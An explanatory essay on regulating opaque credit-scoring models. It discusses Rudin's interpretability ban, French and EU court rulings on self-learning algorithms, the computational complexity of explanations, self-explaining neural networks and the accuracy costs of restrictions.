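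CORELS also helps with the burden of proof under Rudin's ban. A lender cannot show that no good simple model exists just by trying a few and failing. But CORELS finds the best possible rule list for the data, so the lender could use it to prove that no short list fits its records as well as its neural network does, though the proof would not cover scorecards or trees.

### Three ways to write the rule

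Rudin accepts that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, so a law that just said "interpretable models only" would leave lenders guessing. Lawmakers could make it precise in three ways:

- A *class list* names the permitted forms, such as scorecards and decision trees.
- A *size limit* caps a model within its class, for example at 100 endpoints for a tree.
- A *time limit* allows any model, provided that the lender can produce the required explanation within, say, ten minutes.

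A list of permitted model types is the easiest rule to check but also the easiest to evade. A lender could run a neural network on an applicant's file, call the result her "reliability rating", and enter it in a scorecard as a single fact. The scorecard would be on the list, but the applicant would learn only that her rating was too low. To prevent this, any of these rules would have to cover every step from the applicant's file to the decision.

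### Existing bans on self-learning systems

French law lets public authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. When parliament widened this power in 2018, opponents objected that an authority could not know which rules a self-learning algorithm had applied. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC but limited which algorithms an authority can use. The authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. The authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without its control and approval.

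The decision also bars an authority from deciding by algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. When someone appeals within the administration, the authority has to decide again without relying solely on the algorithm. None of this binds a private lender, or an authority that uses an algorithm only as one input to an official's decision.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains*. Under an EU directive, a unit in each member state checks airline passengers' booking data against police databases and "pre-determined" criteria to pick out people who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), these units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human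 intervention or review.

Part of the reason is the word "pre-determined", as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* points out. A system that rewrites its criteria as it runs is not applying criteria that someone set in advance. The Court also worried about opacity, warning that with AI "it might be impossible to understand the reason why" a program produced its result (quoted in Rotenberg, 2022). Passengers have to understand the criteria and the programs well enough to decide whether to go to court. The checks had also wrongly flagged a fairly substantial number of people in 2018 and 2019, so the Court required officials to review every match themselves.

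Rotenberg describes the judgment as a red line for machine learning techniques, but the ban in the press release is narrower. It does not clearly cover a neural network that developers train, review and then freeze, because such a network cannot change its own criteria. Freezing the network does not make it less opaque, though, and a later court could rely on the Court's concern about opacity to extend the ban.

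Neither ban depends on how hard a model is to explain. A scorecard that adjusted its own points every night without review would be unlawful in both settings, even though a clerk could explain any one night's version in a minute. A network with billions of weights might be lawful if those weights were fixed. The duties that accompany the bans are more relevant to how much computation an explanation takes. An authority that must explain its algorithm "in detail" cannot rely solely on a model it cannot explain, so the duty in effect limits how long an explanation can take, without specifying the limit.

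### Which size limits work

A list of permitted model classes would not guarantee that explanations are easy to compute, since the shortest sufficient reason is hard to find even for decision trees, and harder still for rule lists. Ordyniak and colleagues studied which size limits remove this difficulty for decision trees, rule lists, unordered sets of rules, and ensembles of any of these.

Some limits on a model make explanations much easier to compute, while others help only a little. Suppose a lender's model uses n = 100 features and lawmakers cap some other quantity, k, at 10. A method that takes 2^k × n steps then needs about 100,000 steps, while one that takes n^k steps needs 10^20. Both step counts are polynomial in n for any fixed k, but only the first is practical. Problems that can be solved by the first type of method are called *fixed-parameter tractable*.

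For a single tree, capping the length of the reason helps only a little. With 100 features, the lender can check all of the roughly 4.1 million sets of up to four facts, but each extra fact allowed multiplies the work, and Ordyniak and colleagues show that a much better method is unlikely to exist. Capping the number of endpoints at which the tree approves people helps far more. A reason for refusal needs at least one fact from each approving endpoint's list of differences. With ten such endpoints, the lender only has to track which of the ten lists it has covered. There are 1,024 possible combinations, so going through the 100 features one at a time takes about 100,000 steps.

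Limiting the number of rules in a rule list makes it tractable to find a sufficient reason without unnecessary facts. A regulator might instead limit each rule to at most three conditions, because short rules are easy to read. The problem would stay hard, though, because a long enough list of short rules can encode the same kind of puzzle as 3-SAT. For a forest, limiting both the number of trees and the size of each tree makes the problem tractable, but limiting only one of them does not.

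Short rules do help with counterfactuals. To get the applicant to the final "approve" in the loan model's rule list, the lender has to block both refusal rules. It can block the first only by clearing the missed payment, but it can block the second by changing either her job or her debt, so it tries each. If no rule has more than a conditions and the lender allows at most k changes, it explores at most about a^k combinations. With three conditions and four changes, that is 81.

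The table summarises the limits. "Fast" means fixed-parameter tractable, and "slow growth" means polynomial time for any fixed limit, but with an exponent that rises with the limit.

| Model | What the rule caps | Shortest sufficient reason | Smallest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Facts in the explanation | Slow growth | Polynomial without a cap |
| Decision tree | Endpoints with the rarer result | Fast | Polynomial without a cap |
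| Rule set or list | Conditions per rule | Hard | Hard, but fast if the number of changes is capped too |
| Rule set or list | Number of rules | Fast | Fast |
| Ensemble of trees | Number of trees | Hard | Slow growth |
| Ensemble of trees | Size of each tree | Hard | Hard |
| Ensemble of trees | Both number and size | Fast | Fast |

A regulator could use these results to decide which quantity to cap, but not where to set the cap. The general proof translates each model into a logical circuit, and the proof's bound on the circuit's complexity grows exponentially with the number of endpoints or rules. Experiments would be needed to determine whether the cap should be, say, 10 or 200.

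One result suggests that restricting the kinds of model is unnecessary for some purposes. For any model that is quick to run, including a neural network, the lender can find the smallest counterfactual by trying every set of up to k changes. With 100 yes/no features and up to four changes, this takes about 4.1 million runs, or 68 minutes at a millisecond each. If the search finds no counterfactual, the lender can truthfully say that four or fewer changes would not have been enough. With a language model that costs a cent a run, the same search costs about $41,000, but trying only up to two changes costs about $50.

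### What a time limit would allow

A law that permitted only certain classes of model could allow a rule list with thousands of rules but exclude monotonic neural networks, even though finding a sufficient reason for a monotonic network's decision takes only two runs of the network per feature. A time limit would treat both correctly, because it directly restricts how long an explanation takes to compute, which is what lawmakers care about.

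How much a time limit restricts the choice of model depends on the explanation the law requires. Almost any credit model could meet the limit if a lender only has to give a change that would have led to approval, but frontier language models and large imaging networks would fail if the law requires a guaranteed sufficient reason. Lawmakers would still have to decide what explanation an applicant is entitled to before a time limit meant anything.

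The limit would also have to allow for hard cases, because even software that met it on 3,000 randomly chosen refusals could miss it for one refused applicant in 1,000. The simplest rule is that the lender cannot refuse such an applicant until it has an explanation or a loan officer has decided the case afresh. The lender, which chose the model, then bears the expense of any delay or review, and it can rent as many processors as it likes to avoid them.

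### Networks trained to give their own reasons

A developer can also train a neural network to be easier to explain. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues trained networks to produce a short sufficient reason along with each result. Each network has a second output that scores every feature from 0 to 1, and those scoring at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the software runs the network again with those features fixed and the others altered. It penalises the network for wrong results, for results that change on the second run, and for long reasons.

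This roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and increases it further if the software searches for the most damaging alterations. Each explanation then takes almost no time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, existing tools took between two and four and a half minutes to explain each image, while the trained network took about a ten-thousandth of a second.

| Task | How the other features were altered | Change in accuracy | Share of input in the reason | Reasons that held up in tests |
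|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Worst change found within a limit | +0.15% | 1.4% | 99.3% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Worst change found within a limit | −1.96% | 13% | 90.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | Worst change found within a limit | −4.7% | 0.5% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews | Replaced with a blank | −0.89% | 29% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews | Replaced at random | −0.87% | 50% | 95.7% |
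| Pairs of sentences | Replaced with a blank | −0.32% | 39% | 95.9% |
| Pairs of sentences | Replaced at random | −0.61% | 54% | 95.4% |

The clearest gain is speed. On film reviews, an older tool called SIS took 15 seconds to find each reason, though its reasons were shorter and held up almost as often when the other words were blanked out.

No particular reason is guaranteed to be sufficient. Almost one in five of the ImageNet reasons failed when the software searched for a change that would overturn the result. The others passed, but the search can miss such a change, so passing does not prove that a reason is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues also prove that even approximating the size of the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network is intractable in the worst case, and that training does not change this. Their method usually finds short reasons but does not guarantee a short one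 in any given case.

The reasons also hold only for the alterations used in training. The explanation for one negative film review included the words "off" and "Don't", which were enough to classify it once the software had blanked out most of the rest. The reviewer would learn little from that. The method might produce more useful reasons for a loan decision, where each feature is a recognisable fact, but Bassan and colleagues did not test it on credit data.

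A time limit would let a lender use such a network to propose reasons, but the lender should not call a reason guaranteed until a solver has checked it.

### How much accuracy a restriction would cost

The answer varies a great deal by type of data, and the evidence is weaker than either side tends to suggest.

For tables of meaningful facts, such as credit files, Rudin argues that simple models often do as well as complicated ones on properly prepared data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results mattered more because it helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and its most accurate models were simple. This is good evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable. But the evidence dates from 2018 and does not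 come from lending, and Rudin says only that the stronger proposal could "possibly" rule out opaque credit scoring models.

Even a small gap in accuracy can matter. If a lender makes 20,000 decisions a month, a gap of one percentage point means 200 more mistakes a month. A lender can measure the gap on its own records at little cost by training both kinds of model and comparing them on loans new to both, as Rudin's reporting rule would require, but the comparison could not cover the people the lender refused.

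A ban on neural networks would probably do the most harm in medical imaging. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but argues that developers can build in some kinds of interpretability without losing accuracy. The losses of 2% and 4.7% on photographs suggest that this isn't always possible, though they may be a poor guide to scans. Going by the Swedish mammography trial, a hospital that had to give up its opaque network with nothing to replace it would miss about seven more of every 100 cancers at screening. In 2018 Rudin had yet to find a high-stakes task that needed a fully opaque model. The trial doesn't prove that breast screening is such a task, because it didn't test an interpretable model, but the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to withdraw the software.

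On both text tasks, training a network to give reasons reduced performance by less than 1%. But the tasks were simple and the network, BERT, is tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what a bank would lose by giving up a frontier language model that can read payslips, bank statements and letters from employers.

The bank might not have to give up the language model entirely. It could have the model extract facts from the documents, such as "missed payment in March", and let a scorecard make the decision. The applicant would then see each fact and its points, and could object if the model had misread a statement. This works only if she can check the facts. If the model also rated her "general reliability", the bank would again have hidden the decision inside one of the scorecard's inputs.

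### Bad data, hidden proxies and old rules

If an applicant's record wrongly includes someone else's missed payment, a three-rule list can refuse them as readily as a neural network can. But simple models have fewer inputs that can be wrong. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries for a tool with 130 factors, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, 73% of the forms will contain one, compared with 3% for a model that uses three facts.

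A simple model can also discriminate. The three-rule list from Florida explicitly treats 18-year-old men differently from 18-year-old women. A 1928 scoring system, which Rudin describes as an early example of the form, added points to a prisoner's predicted risk of breaking parole for being a "recent immigrant". Anyone who reads these models can see the problem and argue about it, which is an advantage over a network. The problem is harder to see when a model uses a fact that is correlated with the trait instead of the trait itself. Age and criminal history were both correlated with race in all of Rudin's recidivism data, and a postcode on a scorecard may be too. An examiner can see from the scorecard that the postcode affects the score, but not which groups it disadvantages.

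Restrictions also go out of date. If lawmakers had responded to Rudin in 2018 by banning neural networks from lending, they would have banned monotonic ones too, three years before Marques-Silva and colleagues published a quick way to explain them. A size limit based on what solvers could handle in 2018 would also have become outdated. A time limit adjusts as software improves, and so does Rudin's ban, since a better simple model would make the opaque one unlawful. But under Rudin's ban, a model that was legal when a lender bought it could become illegal when a rival publishes a better scorecard. Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring a new comparison whenever a lender retrains or replaces its model, and giving the lender a fixed period to switch.
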